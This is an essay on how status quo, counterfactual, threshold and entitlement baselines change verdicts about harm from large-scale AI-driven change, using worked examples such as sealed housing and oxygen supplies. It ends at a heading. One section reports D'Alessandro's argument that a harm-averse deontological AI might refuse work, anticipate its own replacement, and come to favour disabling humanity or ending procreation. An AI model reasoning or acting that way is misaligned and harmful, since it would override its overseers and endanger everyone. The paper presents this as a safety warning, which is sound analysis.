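# Status quo baselines in judging large-scale change caused by AI

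## What a baseline is and how it changes the verdict

In ethics, law and economics, a baseline is the state or course of events that people compare an outcome with when they call it a harm or a benefit. Someone who says that a flood harmed a shopkeeper is comparing the flooded shop with the same shop dry. The comparison is usually too obvious to mention, but it becomes less obvious when a change is very large, when it takes years, or when other things would have changed in the meantime anyway. Advanced AI might bring changes with all of these features, since systems able to do most human work could remake industry, housing and the natural environment for everyone alive. Two people can then agree on everything that happened and everything that would have happened otherwise, but disagree on whether the change did harm because they use different baselines.

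In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, the philosopher Immerman uses "baseline" for the situation that a theory of harm compares an action's outcome with. An action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than in that situation. If welfare could be measured on a scale, we could subtract the person's welfare on the baseline from their welfare after the action. A negative result would be a harm and a positive one a benefit.

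Some philosophers resist measuring harm by subtracting a baseline. On one view, people are harmed by being badly off, whatever the alternative. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) contrasts this with the view that harm consists in being worse off. But "badly off" needs a cut-off, and a fixed cut-off is also a baseline (a threshold baseline).

### Status quo, counterfactual and default

The status quo is the present state of affairs, but the phrase can refer to two different baselines. The earlier-state baseline is how things stood before the change. The no-action baseline also takes into account where things were already heading, so later events are compared with how things would have gone had the agent not acted.

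The no-action baseline rests on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, so nobody can observe it. The earlier-state baseline needs only a record of the past. Immerman counts this in its favour, since counterfactuals have caused philosophers plenty of trouble on other subjects, but he rejects the earlier-state baseline because of cases like one he calls Slow Decline. A patient has a disease that makes him feel worse and worse, and his doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline but doesn't stop it. He is worse off after the treatment than before it, so a before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of the disease to the treatment and counts the doctor's help as a harm. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones who have the same disease.

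Regulators mostly compare an action with what would happen without it, rather than with conditions beforehand. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2017), defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed action. Hay and Xie (2023) compared the 2003 text of Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of rules, with a 2023 draft revision. Both versions encourage agencies to forecast the world without the rule, allowing for changes in the market, other regulations and how far firms comply. On pollution damage, the Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a set of slides on the US rules, defines the baseline as the condition a natural resource would be in today without the release, which may differ from its condition before the release. For example, if a river was already silting up before a chemical spill,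 the spill may not have caused all of the silt found there afterward.

European law requires both readings in one clause. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), which governs environmental impact assessment, requires a description of the current state of the environment, which it calls the "baseline scenario", and an outline of how that state would probably evolve without the project. The outline need only cover natural changes that can be assessed "with reasonable effort", a limit that reasonably allows for how uncertain such forecasts are.

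Even the phrase "had the agent not acted" is ambiguous. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, points out that an agent can fail to act by being present but inactive, or by being absent altogether. The difference may be slight for a person on a riverbank, but it could be enormous for an AI system that already runs a country's electricity. If the system sat idle, the lights would go out. If nobody had ever built it, people would presumably still be running an older grid. Norcross argues more broadly that a statement of harm always depends on some alternative action. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, disputes this and defends the ordinary statement that an act harmed someone, with no alternative named.

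The remaining term, "default", means the option or level of welfare that people treat as normal in a given situation. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, which they stress need not be inaction. In a hospital, it might be the standard treatment. Whoever applies their definition has to choose the default, much as researchers running a drug trial have to choose what the control group will receive.

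Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action, and two of their examples show how much the verdict depends on that default. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs in one example and tipping a waiter in the other, but decides against it each time. The two cases can be given exactly the same causes and amounts of welfare, yet few people would say that he harmed Robin, while many Americans would say that he harmed the waiter, who lives partly on tips and nearly always gets one. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, keeping the money would not count as harm. Keeping the clubs can count as harm if Robin is the caddy of a professional golfer who has bought him new clubs at the start of every season. Beckers and colleagues give no rule for choosing the default and accept that reasonable people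 will choose differently. They regard this as a merit of their definition because it shows where the disagreement lies, though it also means that the definition cannot settle it.

### A worked example: sealed housing

Suppose AI-run industry spreads until its waste and emissions make the outdoors unlivable. The AI running it houses everyone in sealed buildings with filtered air and radiation shielding. Ten years later, one resident has a welfare of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. All numbers in this example are invented.

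Just before the change, her welfare was 60. Her town was in decline, and without the AI she would by now be at 50. Without any human-made conditions (things people have built, operate or protect, such as heated housing or filtered air), she would be at 5. Suppose she also has a rightful claim to a life at 70, which she has never had. That life might include a share of the industry's earnings and some way of going outside. Under the best policy open to the AI, which might have kept the industry away from inhabited land, she would be at 90.

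| Baseline | What it means for the resident | Welfare on the baseline | Difference (55 minus the baseline) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier-state | Her life just before the change | 60 | −5 | Slight harm |
| No-action | Her life today had the AI not acted | 50 | +5 | Slight benefit |
| Bare-nature | Her life without any human-made conditions | 5 | +50 | Large benefit |
| Entitlement | The life to which she has a claim | 70 | −15 | Harm |
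| Best policy | Her life had the AI done the best it could | 90 | −35 | Large harm |

The verdicts range from a benefit of 50 points to a harm of 35, even though her welfare is 55 in every row. Five people could agree on all six numbers and still each defend a different row.

In practice they would disagree about the numbers as well. Somebody might have measured the 60 and the 55, but the 50, the 5 and the 90 are counterfactual, and the 70 depends on an argument about rights. Better evidence could narrow a disagreement about how fast the town was declining, but no evidence about the town can settle whether to compare her life with the old town, the declining town or the town she had a right to. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute on a smaller scale. A hospital reads brain scans with an AI system that is more accurate than doctors overall, but the system misses an operable tumour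 and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may both accept that a human would probably have caught the tumour. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

The best-policy row has the weakest claim to the word "harm". Falling short of the best that somebody could have done for you is ordinarily a missed benefit, which is why Robin has no complaint about the golf clubs. The entitlement row is harder to dismiss. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argues that denying a person what is due to him can harm him even if he ends up no worse off than before. Someone who agrees with Raz will think that the resident has lost 15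 points, although she has never been above 60.

The date of the comparison matters too. Suppose that her welfare fell to 55 on the day of the move and stayed there, and that without the AI it would have fallen evenly from 60 to 50 over the ten years. After one year the no-action baseline is 59, so the AI has left her 4 points worse off. After five years the baseline is 55 and there is no difference. After that she is better off with the AI, and the gain reaches the table's +5 in the tenth year. Her total welfare over the decade is the same as it would have been without the AI. So people who choose the no-action baseline also have to choose a date for the comparison, or decide to add up the years instead.

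Much in law and policy depends on the verdict. The American pollution rules described in the Joint Assessment Team's slides are meant to return damaged resources to baseline and to compensate for the uses lost in the meantime. If a court applied a rule of that kind to the resident's welfare in the tenth year, the owners of the AI industry would have to make up 5 points on the earlier-state baseline, 15 on the entitlement baseline, and none on the no-action baseline.

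### Whether it harms, whether it is wrong, whether to do it

People use the word "baseline" when answering three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a change harms someone, whether that harm is wrong, and whether the change is worth making. The table is directly relevant only to whether the change harms the resident.

Harm and wrongness come apart in both directions. Immerman gives the case of a parent who throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler. The rock injures the dog, so the parent has harmed it, and the parent was right to throw. In the other direction, a person who promises to do something nice for the in-laws, and does rather less than promised, breaks an obligation and may still leave the in-laws better off. (On Raz's view the two are harder to separate, because he counts a failure of duty as itself a way of harming.)

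Judging whether a harm was justified can also require a different comparison from the one used to establish the harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a highway, eight seconds from a collision. The system works on the assumption that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, the man at the wheel. They score an uninjured Bob at 1, Bob after the fence at 0.5, and Bob after the collision at 0. If the default is an uninjured Bob, the car has harmed him. The manufacturer can answer that the harm was justified because the only alternative in the car's design was to continue into the collision, which was worse. Bob thinks the car could have alerted him, and he believes he would then have steered clear. Whether he is right depends on his driving, but the dispute is now about which options to count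 rather than the baseline for harm.

The 90 in the sealed-housing example plays the same role as Bob's alert. It is a poor measure of how much the AI harmed the resident, but it is a very good reason to doubt the excuse that whoever ran the AI had done what they could for her. They could say that if sealed buildings were the only alternative to the town's decline, but the excuse fails because a policy worth 90 was available.

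Whether the change is worth making depends on how it affects everyone and on what the alternatives are. A neighbour whose welfare was 20 in a slum, and who is now also at 55, has gained 35 points, and a planner might accept the resident's loss of 5 for that gain. The planner can also compare the resident's welfare under each option: 90 under the best policy, 55 in sealed housing, and 50 if the AI does nothing. Measured from a baseline of 60, these are +30, −5 and −10; from a baseline of 5, they are +85, +50 and +45. The order is the same either way, so the baseline does not affect the choice for someone who only wants the highest welfare.

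The baseline affects the choice again as soon as the planner gives harm a special weight, for instance by adopting a rule that the AI must never leave anyone below the baseline. Suppose the best policy is unavailable and the rule uses the earlier-state baseline of 60. Sealed housing, at 55, then breaks the rule, so the AI does nothing and the resident ends up at 50.

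## Four philosophical baselines for harm

A rule that forbids an AI from leaving anyone below the baseline depends on an account of harm, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The philosopher Ben Bradley surveyed the attempts and wrote that "we find a mess" (quoted by Beckers and colleagues). The main accounts differ in what they compare a person's condition with, and there is a good argument for each.

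### What each account compares

The simplest account uses the earlier-state baseline, on which an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before. This fits the way people talk about injuries, but the case of Slow Decline seemed to refute it, since the doctor helped the patient and the patient still got worse. *What it means for an event to harm* keeps the earlier-state baseline but adds the requirement that the event cause the person to be worse off. The disease caused the patient's decline and the treatment didn't, so the doctor did him no harm. With this requirement, a record of the past is no longer enough to tell whether an event did harm, because we also need to know what caused the change. Both versions have trouble with blocked improvements. If someone destroys the medicine that was about to cure a bedridden patient, the patient is no worse off than before, but most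 people would say he has been harmed.

*Doing Harm* states the counterfactual comparative account in its usual form: an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off had it not occurred. Applied to an agent's action, this is the no-action baseline. It fits our intuitions about both the doctor and the destroyed medicine, and it explains what is bad about a painless death. Someone who dies at thirty feels nothing afterward but misses decades of life, and the better those decades would have been, the greater the harm. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, reports that Bradley considers this the most plausible account available but thinks the problems of omission and preemption are fatal to it.

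The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman reject comparisons with other times and other possible worlds. For Shiffrin, pain, injury and disability are harms because they set a person's experience or circumstances against their will. Harman holds that an action harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, one worse in some way than normal health, which makes normal health a threshold baseline. Their approach is most convincing for somebody born with a painful disease. She was never better off, and perhaps she could not have existed without the disease, but it would be strange to deny that the pain harms her. The approach is less convincing for people whose abilities are well above average. A brilliant scientist whose stroke leaves her with average abilities has lost a great deal, even though she is not below normal health.

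The entitlement baseline compares people with what they are owed. The philosopher James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies. The refusal saved the man's life, but he still has a complaint against the airline, and the entitlement baseline explains what it is. (Many philosophers would say that the airline wronged him without harming him. On Raz's view it may have done both.)

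This account has trouble with lightning, which harms people but owes them nothing. It also risks being circular. *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, which defends a different account, notes that harm is essential to several moral principles, including the doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If we must know what people are owed to tell what harms them, we can't use harm to explain what they are owed.

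### Hard cases

Philosophers test these accounts on cases where most people have a firm opinion and the accounts imply different verdicts. The table shows the verdict each account most naturally implies in four of these cases.

| Case | Worse than before | Counterfactual | Bad state or threshold | Worse than owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trader arms a dictator who would have bought the same weapons elsewhere | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
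| Batman keeps the golf clubs he had bought for Robin | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| A block of gold breaks the arm of the man who gets to keep it | Benefit overall | Benefit overall | Harm | Harm |
| A policy leads to the birth of badly-off people who would otherwise never have existed | No verdict | No harm if their lives are worth living | Harm if they fall below the threshold | Harm if they are owed more |

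The arms trader is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about a harm that another cause would otherwise have brought about. In MacAskill and Mogensen's version (*The Paralysis Argument*, 2019), the trader knows that the dictator will use the weapons to murder civilians and that a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale if she doesn't. The civilians would have been no better off if she had refused. MacAskill and Mogensen think she should refuse anyway, and that anyone who accepts the counterfactual account will struggle to explain why.

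Derek Parfit's suggested answer, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is that several acts can harm people together even if none does so alone. If no trader had sold the weapons, the civilians would have been better off. This seems right about the group, but each trader can still say, correctly on the counterfactual account, that her own sale harmed nobody. An AI company that builds a dangerous system because a rival would otherwise build it could say the same.

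The golf clubs example was originally Bradley's objection to the counterfactual account. In the original version, which Hanna repeats in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, Batman buys the clubs intending to give them to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier if Batman had not decided to keep them, so on the counterfactual account the decision harmed Robin. One reply is to accept this and add that harming someone slightly need not be wrong. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, prefers to distinguish between there being a harm and someone having done harm, so that Robin can suffer a harm that Batman did not do. In reply, *Doing Harm* raises three sets of problems for Klocksiem's approach.

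The dispute matters more as the agent becomes more powerful. If withholding a benefit is a harm, an AI system that could make everyone rich harms everyone each day it doesn't. But if it is never a harm, the same system could keep a vaccine from a dying city without harming anyone. The entitlement account avoids both results, but applying it requires knowing what a powerful system owes people.

In Shiffrin's falling gold case, a rich man wants to share his wealth with a neighbouring island whose people are already comfortable. He can't land there or contact them, so he drops blocks of gold, each worth $5 million, from a plane. One block breaks a man's arm. The man may well be glad on balance, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has harmed him and that the gold doesn't justify the harm. She contrasts the donor, who only adds a benefit nobody asked for, with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious person's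 arm while saving them from a greater harm.

A defender of the counterfactual account can distinguish harm in one respect from harm overall. The man would have had an intact arm without the gold, so the gold harmed him in that respect and benefited him overall. This answers the simple form of the objection, but not Shiffrin's claim that averting a harm can justify an injury when conferring a benefit can't. To explain that, the defender has to appeal to something else, such as the man's right to decide what happens to his body. The same issue would arise if a developer, without asking anyone, deployed a system that made everyone richer but injured some of them.

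Matthew Hanser, another critic, objects that the counterfactual account treats causing a loss the same as preventing a gain. Suppose one man blinds a sighted person, and another stops a surgeon from restoring a blind person's sight. Both victims would otherwise have been able to see, but Hanser thinks our intuitions give more weight to the first kind of case. Defenders of the account can reply that our intuitions don't always follow this pattern. Where they do, the reason may be that most of the blameworthy harms we come across involve somebody actively causing something, and we carry that association over to cases where it doesn't belong. This reply is plausible but hard to test, since almost any intuition could be explained away in a similar way.

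Hanser proposes instead that harm is fundamentally an event, the loss of a basic good such as sight, rather than a state that is worse than another. This explains the scientist's stroke well but applies less easily to people who never had the good. A child born in a sealed building has not lost the outdoors, so an account based on loss needs a further idea to explain what might be wrong with her position.

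### When the change decides who exists

The child in the sealed building raises a further difficulty, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. He imagined a community that chooses to use up its resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But the choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive is someone who would never have been born if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, none of them can say they would have been better off if the community had chosen differently.

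This happens constantly, because small changes in timing can affect who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises an egg, and that a single car journey slightly alters the timing of countless other people's days. Environmental ethicists have run into the same problem with animals. Introducing a special issue of *Diálogos* (2024), Shawn Simpson describes an argument by Purves and Hale that we can't really say climate change harms animals that owe their existence to it.

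Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, lists non-identity among five serious objections to that account. Its defenders can follow Parfit and say that the depleting community harmed no one, because different people would have existed otherwise, but did wrong by bringing about a worse future than it could have. This view is reasonable, but it no longer explains the wrong by harm. Supporters of a threshold can still explain it that way, since an act can cause someone to exist and also cause them to be in a bad state. But they have to set the threshold carefully, because every life contains some pain, and too demanding a standard would imply that every parent harms their child. On the entitlement account, a child might be owed clean air, but it is unclear how anyone could have met that claim if no available choice would have given that same child clean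 air.

MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by a single everyday action owed their existence to it. A change to the whole world would have this effect much sooner. If AI-run industry altered everybody's work, housing and travel within a few months, hardly any child conceived afterward would have existed without the change. Unless people came to live far longer, almost everyone alive a century later would owe their existence to it.

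A child born in the sealed housing two years after the move has the same welfare as the resident, 55. She did not exist before the move and would not exist without it, so neither the earlier-state nor the counterfactual account counts her as harmed, provided that a life at 55 is worth living. A threshold account counts her as harmed if the threshold is 60 but not if it is 40. If she is owed a life at 70, as the resident was, she is 15 points short.

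So a critic of the change who relies on either of the first two accounts will be able to point to fewer and fewer victims as the people who were alive at the start die, even if the housing does not improve. This is a strong reason not to rely on those accounts alone for changes that last several generations.

The counterfactual baseline is also hard to estimate when a change reaches everyone, because there is no untreated group to compare them with, as there would be in a drug trial. An estimate of what the world would have been like without the change might be defensible after one year, but after fifty years it would depend on inventions, wars and elections that never took place. The counterfactual account could still be correct about what harm is, but it would be of little use in deciding whether a particular change had done harm. Threshold and entitlement baselines are easier to apply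 because they require only measurements of how people are living and a standard to compare them with.

### The paralysis argument

The same facts about birth and causation lead to trouble of another kind when an agent treats harm as much weightier than benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that common moral principles, applied to the long-run effects of what we do, imply that we should do almost nothing. They mean this as a problem for the principles, not as advice. Their reasoning can be broken into nine premises:

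1. Almost anything we do changes, or risks changing, who is born.
2. Through the people born as a result, each action leads to vast numbers of harms and benefits that nobody can foresee.
3. We have no more reason to expect benefits than harms among these effects.
4. The reason against doing a harm is stronger than the reason to confer a benefit of the same size.
5. The reason against doing a harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm.
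6. Benefits have no matching asymmetry: the reason to confer a benefit is no stronger, or not nearly as much stronger, than the reason to let it happen.
7. When we don't know what will happen, we should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.
8. By keeping still, we mostly allow the future to happen instead of making it happen.
9. The unforeseeable effects are so numerous that they outweigh the foreseeable ones.

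To see how the premises combine, suppose, with invented numbers, that driving to the supermarket will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others, and that if the agent stays home, just as many deaths and rescues will occur, but the agent will only allow them. Each death the agent causes counts as −2, each death the agent allows counts as −1, and each life saved counts as +1, whether the agent causes or allows the rescue. Driving scores −2,000 for the deaths and +1,000 for the rescues, a total of −1,000. Staying home scores −1,000 and +1,000, a total of zero. To score as well as staying home, the trip would need some other benefit worth as much as saving 1,000 lives.

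The arithmetic depends on premise 6, because going out would also score zero if saving a life oneself had a weight of 2. MacAskill and Mogensen reject that idea with a case in which you have one vial of medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people whom you can't reach. Clearly you should let them save the five. But most people think it wrong to kill one person in order to save five, so if saving people yourself had as much extra weight as killing them yourself, you would have to save the one.

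Critics have tried to avoid the conclusion by objecting to almost every step of the argument. James Lenman holds that effects nobody could foresee are ordinarily of no moral concern. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no sensible place to draw the line, because any fixed probability low enough to ignore for one death would also allow us to ignore the same probability of a million deaths. Others might say that we do not do harm when it comes about through other people's choices, but an arms trader seems to do harm in exactly that way. We can also do harm through a long and obscure causal chain. If someone presses a button that starts a mysterious machine with millions of parts, and a member of the audience dies as a result, the person who pressed the button killed them.

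The choice of baseline also affects the argument. On the counterfactual account, an action can harm only people who would have existed without it, which limits the number of victims. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that, for a trip to the shops, the limit takes effect too slowly to matter, and that philosophers who accept strong rules against harming mostly reject the counterfactual account anyway. The first answer is weaker for a change that alters nearly every conception within months, because the number of possible victims would then stop growing almost at once.

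Premise 8 is also open to doubt. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move, lying still seems like killing them. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but they are not fully confident that their argument favours keeping still. If it doesn't, they think it probably requires something almost as unattractive, such as living without ever planning or intending anything.

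Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that special rules against harm should cover only harms that we intend or use as a means. Such rules would not forbid driving to the supermarket even if the trip led to accidents in the next century, because the driver neither intends those accidents nor uses them as a means. However, Chappell expects that most defenders of special rules against harm would also want them to forbid a driver to run over one person as a side effect of hurrying to rescue five.

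The most promising reply seems to be in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023). Unruh thinks the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an action does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. For any given person in the distant future, a drive to the supermarket is as likely to prevent an accident as to cause one, so it does not raise anyone's risk.

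The reply has awkward consequences in other cases. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow a case from Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an AI-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so buying it could lower everyone's risk of death. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use the ambulance, while Unruh's principle seems to remove the special reason against using it. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* reports a similar case from Kowalczyk, in which pushing a person hidden in a suitcase off a bridge would lower everyone's risk of death from two thirds to one third, and deontologists disagree about whether to push.

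Tenenbaum argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that deontologists should not multiply the strength of a duty by a probability, which would undermine premise 7. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* questions premise 5 on the grounds that the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not matter in the right way to the people who suffer the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen themselves suggest keeping the premises and devoting one's life to improving the very long-term future, because the expected benefits of doing so are large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms. They accept that this would be extremely demanding.

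### AI systems that follow deontological rules

People who find the paralysis argument convincing will probably carry on as usual, but D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, worries that an AI system might act on it. He argues that deontology, the family of moral theories built around duties and prohibitions, may be less safe for a machine than its many rules against harm suggest, because a sufficiently strong aversion to causing harm could make human extinction look attractive. He concentrates on moderate versions of deontology, in which harms outweigh equal benefits by a large but finite factor, so that killing one person to save one is wrong but killing one to save a million may not be.

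D'Alessandro's main example is having children. Anyone who is born will experience pains and pleasures, and in his argument, causing the pains counts as harming and causing the pleasures counts as benefiting. If harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the goods in a typical life are not dramatically greater than the bads, then having children is impermissible. David Benatar had already argued against procreation, but from the much bleaker claim that most lives are very bad, which is unnecessary given a strict asymmetry between harms and benefits. The paralysis argument extends the prohibition from having children to nearly everything else.

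A system with these principles might refuse requests or switch itself off, but D'Alessandro thinks that people would probably replace one that kept refusing, and that the system might foresee this. It might also expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle other galaxies or produce digital minds in enormous numbers. If the system counts that as its own future wrongdoing and wants to commit as few wrongs as possible, disabling roughly 10 billion people now could seem much better than helping to create 10²³ or more later. A system that refused to commit any wrong, even to avoid committing more later, might still try to persuade a small group of leaders that humanity should stop having children.

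D'Alessandro considers several repairs. Developers could add absolute safety rules to the moral theory, but a rule against any chance of serious harm would forbid almost every action and so bring back paralysis. A rule with a probability cut-off needs another way to choose between two forbidden options, such as causing a thousand deaths and causing extinction. Developers could also reduce the weight on harm to, say, twice the weight on benefit, which might make having children permissible. But the closer the two weights are, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, on which only the goodness of outcomes matters. D'Alessandro endorses Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument, though the reply less clearly helps with procreation, since a possible child faces no risk of pain until someone creates her.

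The paper contains no experiments, and it assumes for the sake of argument that developers could give a system any moral principles they chose. Its argument also depends on the system holding its theory more rigidly than most people would. D'Alessandro acknowledges that someone who found that their favourite theory recommended extinction would usually take this as evidence against the theory. He thinks we can't count on an AI to do the same. This warning is fair for a system that reasons from a few fixed principles, but a system that had learned from a wide range of human moral judgments might well share people's reluctance to accept such a conclusion.

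The argument about children also depends on a baseline. It treats the pains in an ordinary life as harms that the parents caused, which is natural if harm means being in a bad state. On the counterfactual account, parents do not harm a child overall if her life is worth living, because she would not have been better off had they never conceived her. A developer could block the argument by building this account into the system. But the system would then not classify a future of sealed buildings as harming later generations, as long as their lives were worth living and they would not otherwise have been born.

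## Air, shelter and radiation protection as human-made conditions

Someone who spent their whole life in a sealed building would need somebody to keep the air filters running. People outdoors need air and protection from radiation just as much, but for the most part nobody supplies these, so nobody can cut them off. This difference seems important, but it is not obvious why, since the air may be equally good to breathe in both places.

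### Four kinds of condition

The conditions people need to live differ in what sustains them. Some are natural, such as Earth's magnetic field, which comes from molten iron moving in the planet's core and deflects charged particles from space. Others are natural but last only because people refrain from destroying them. The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and it is recovering because governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that break it down. People have to build a house, but it then stands for decades with occasional repairs. The air in a space station stays breathable only while machines make oxygen and remove the carbon dioxide the crew breathe out.

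| Kind of condition | Example | What keeps it going | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | The magnetic field | Processes that nobody controls | A natural change, probably over centuries or longer |
| Natural, protected by restraint | The ozone layer | People not releasing certain chemicals | Renewed emissions, over years or decades |
| Built and then self-sustaining | A house | Its own structure | Demolition in a day, or neglect over decades |
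| Continuously operated | Air in a space station | Machinery, power and attention | A stoppage, fatal within hours or days |

Protection from radiation can fall under any of these headings. On Earth it comes from the magnetic field, the atmosphere and the ozone layer. Settlers on Mars might cover their roofs with soil, which would then need little attention. *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, by Richards, Cernev and colleagues, describes a continuously operated version on a space station, in which an AI system monitors radiation and an autonomous system positions a shield. Unlike a layer of soil, this protection depends on a signal between the two systems, and if the signal failed, the health of everyone on the station could suffer.

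Someone who opens the valves of a Moon base kills its residents as surely as someone who gasses a mountain village kills the villagers, and it is no excuse that the residents' air came from a machine. Of the baselines in the sealed-housing table, only the bare-nature baseline depends directly on where a condition came from. Under that baseline, the villagers' air is part of their starting point, while the residents' air is a benefit given to them, so a supplier that gave the residents barely enough air to stay conscious would still have benefited them.

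The best argument for caring whether a condition is human-made is that keeping it going takes somebody's effort, and people generally have a right to stop working. But this argument is about who maintains the condition now, which may have little to do with who made it. If a family's great-grandparents built the house they live in, a stranger has no right to knock it down just because it is artificial. A country that resumed releasing the banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer could claim that it was only ending a service to everyone else. This would be a bad argument, because refraining from damaging something is not normally a service to the people who depend on it. It is harder to judge cases in which somebody really is doing the work and wants to stop.

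### Removing, ceasing to maintain and never providing

Suppose the people on a Moon base run out of oxygen and die. Someone who had dismantled their oxygen plant would have killed them, while someone who had refused to build one would have let them die, perhaps inexcusably. It is less clear whether an operator who stopped servicing an existing plant would have killed them or let them die.

Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man seems to have allowed the death rather than killed anyone. Yet many readers take Philippa Foot's account of allowing harm to require an existing threat, and it is odd to say that the neighbour was in danger while he was still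 warm. Woollard answers that the threat need not come first, but it must be independent of the man in the right way, as cold weather is. She accepts that "in the right way" needs more explanation. The vacuum outside a Moon base is independent of the operator in much the same sense.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, examined which withdrawals of life-saving aid or protection are killings and which are cases of letting die. Lange retells two of his examples in *On Fetal Rights*. In Dutch Boy, a boy sees a dike beginning to crack and plugs it with his finger. He tries for several hours to alert other people but fails. Bored and hungry, he takes his finger out, and several people die in the flood. In Pipe Sealer, someone notices a crack in a pipe that threatens to spill poison into another person's water supply. He repairs it but later returns and removes the repair,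 and the other person dies of poisoning.

McMahan holds that the boy lets people die but the pipe sealer kills. Both supplied the protection, and both ended it with a deliberate movement, but the dike still needed the boy's finger, while the sealed pipe needed nothing more from anyone. As Lange states McMahan's principles, withdrawing protection is letting die if you provided it yourself and it either needs more from you or hasn't started to work yet. It is killing if somebody else provided the protection, or if you provided it and it was already complete and self-sustaining.

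The criterion of who supplied the protection comes from a pair of cases about a burning building. In one, a firefighter sets up a net for someone who has jumped, then moves it to catch two other people. In the other, the jumper's enemy takes the net away. McMahan says that the firefighter lets the jumper die and the enemy kills him. The net stands up by itself but hasn't caught the jumper yet, so it counts as protection that has not started to work. The enemy's malice might distort our judgment, so in Woollard's versions the person who moves the net always needs it to save his wife from another fire. He merely refuses to let the jumper use the net if it is his own, but if it belongs to the jumper, he does harm, and Woollard thinks he acts wrongly.

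This variation supports McMahan's verdicts but bases them on who owns the net, and the owner of a thing is not always the person who supplied it. Lange reports an example from Julie Tannenbaum in which someone gives your winter coat to a freezing man, and you take it back to save your own life. McMahan's wording implies that you kill him, because you did not supply the coat, but Tannenbaum thinks you let him die. Ownership seems the better criterion here, and Lange thinks the principles could be reworded to allow for it.

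The requirement of continuing effort has a similar weakness. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) points out that McMahan does not always require the provider to do anything more. A life-support machine can count as needing further contributions merely because it keeps using resources that "properly belong" to the provider. The paper objects that this test already relies on a moral judgment. If we call a withdrawal "letting die" because the provider had a right to withdraw, we can't then explain the right by saying that the provider only let someone die. This objection seems correct as far as it goes. But who has a right to the machinery is usually one of the main questions in a dispute about an air supply, so making it explicit may be an improvement.

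On the article's account, letting something happen means deciding not to cause a change that would have prevented it. Removing a patient's feeding tube causes his death, while not replacing an empty nutrition bag lets him die. With software, this distinction can depend on trivial details. One controller might run an oxygen plant until it receives an instruction to stop, while another might shut the plant down every hour unless it receives an instruction to continue. If both operators decided to cut off the oxygen for the same reasons, the first would cause the residents' deaths and the second would allow them. It is hard to believe that the residents' complaint depends on how the controller was programmed.

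Doing harm and allowing it may not be the only two categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Barry and Øverland put removing a barrier in a third category between the two. They hold that an agent must give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid allowing harm, and more still to avoid doing harm. This fits the oxygen plant fairly well. A company might reasonably refuse to build a plant that would lose money, but the same loss would be a poor reason to dismantle one with people inside the base. Their view leaves open how large a loss would justify dismantling it.

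Calling the act "letting die" does not make it permissible. McMahan himself says that a mother who fails to feed her baby lets it die, and nobody thinks this excuses her. Woollard imagines someone who pulls his net away from a falling person just to protect its expensive frame from the heat. Many people would call that murder, even if the net was his.

### An AI that built the air supply

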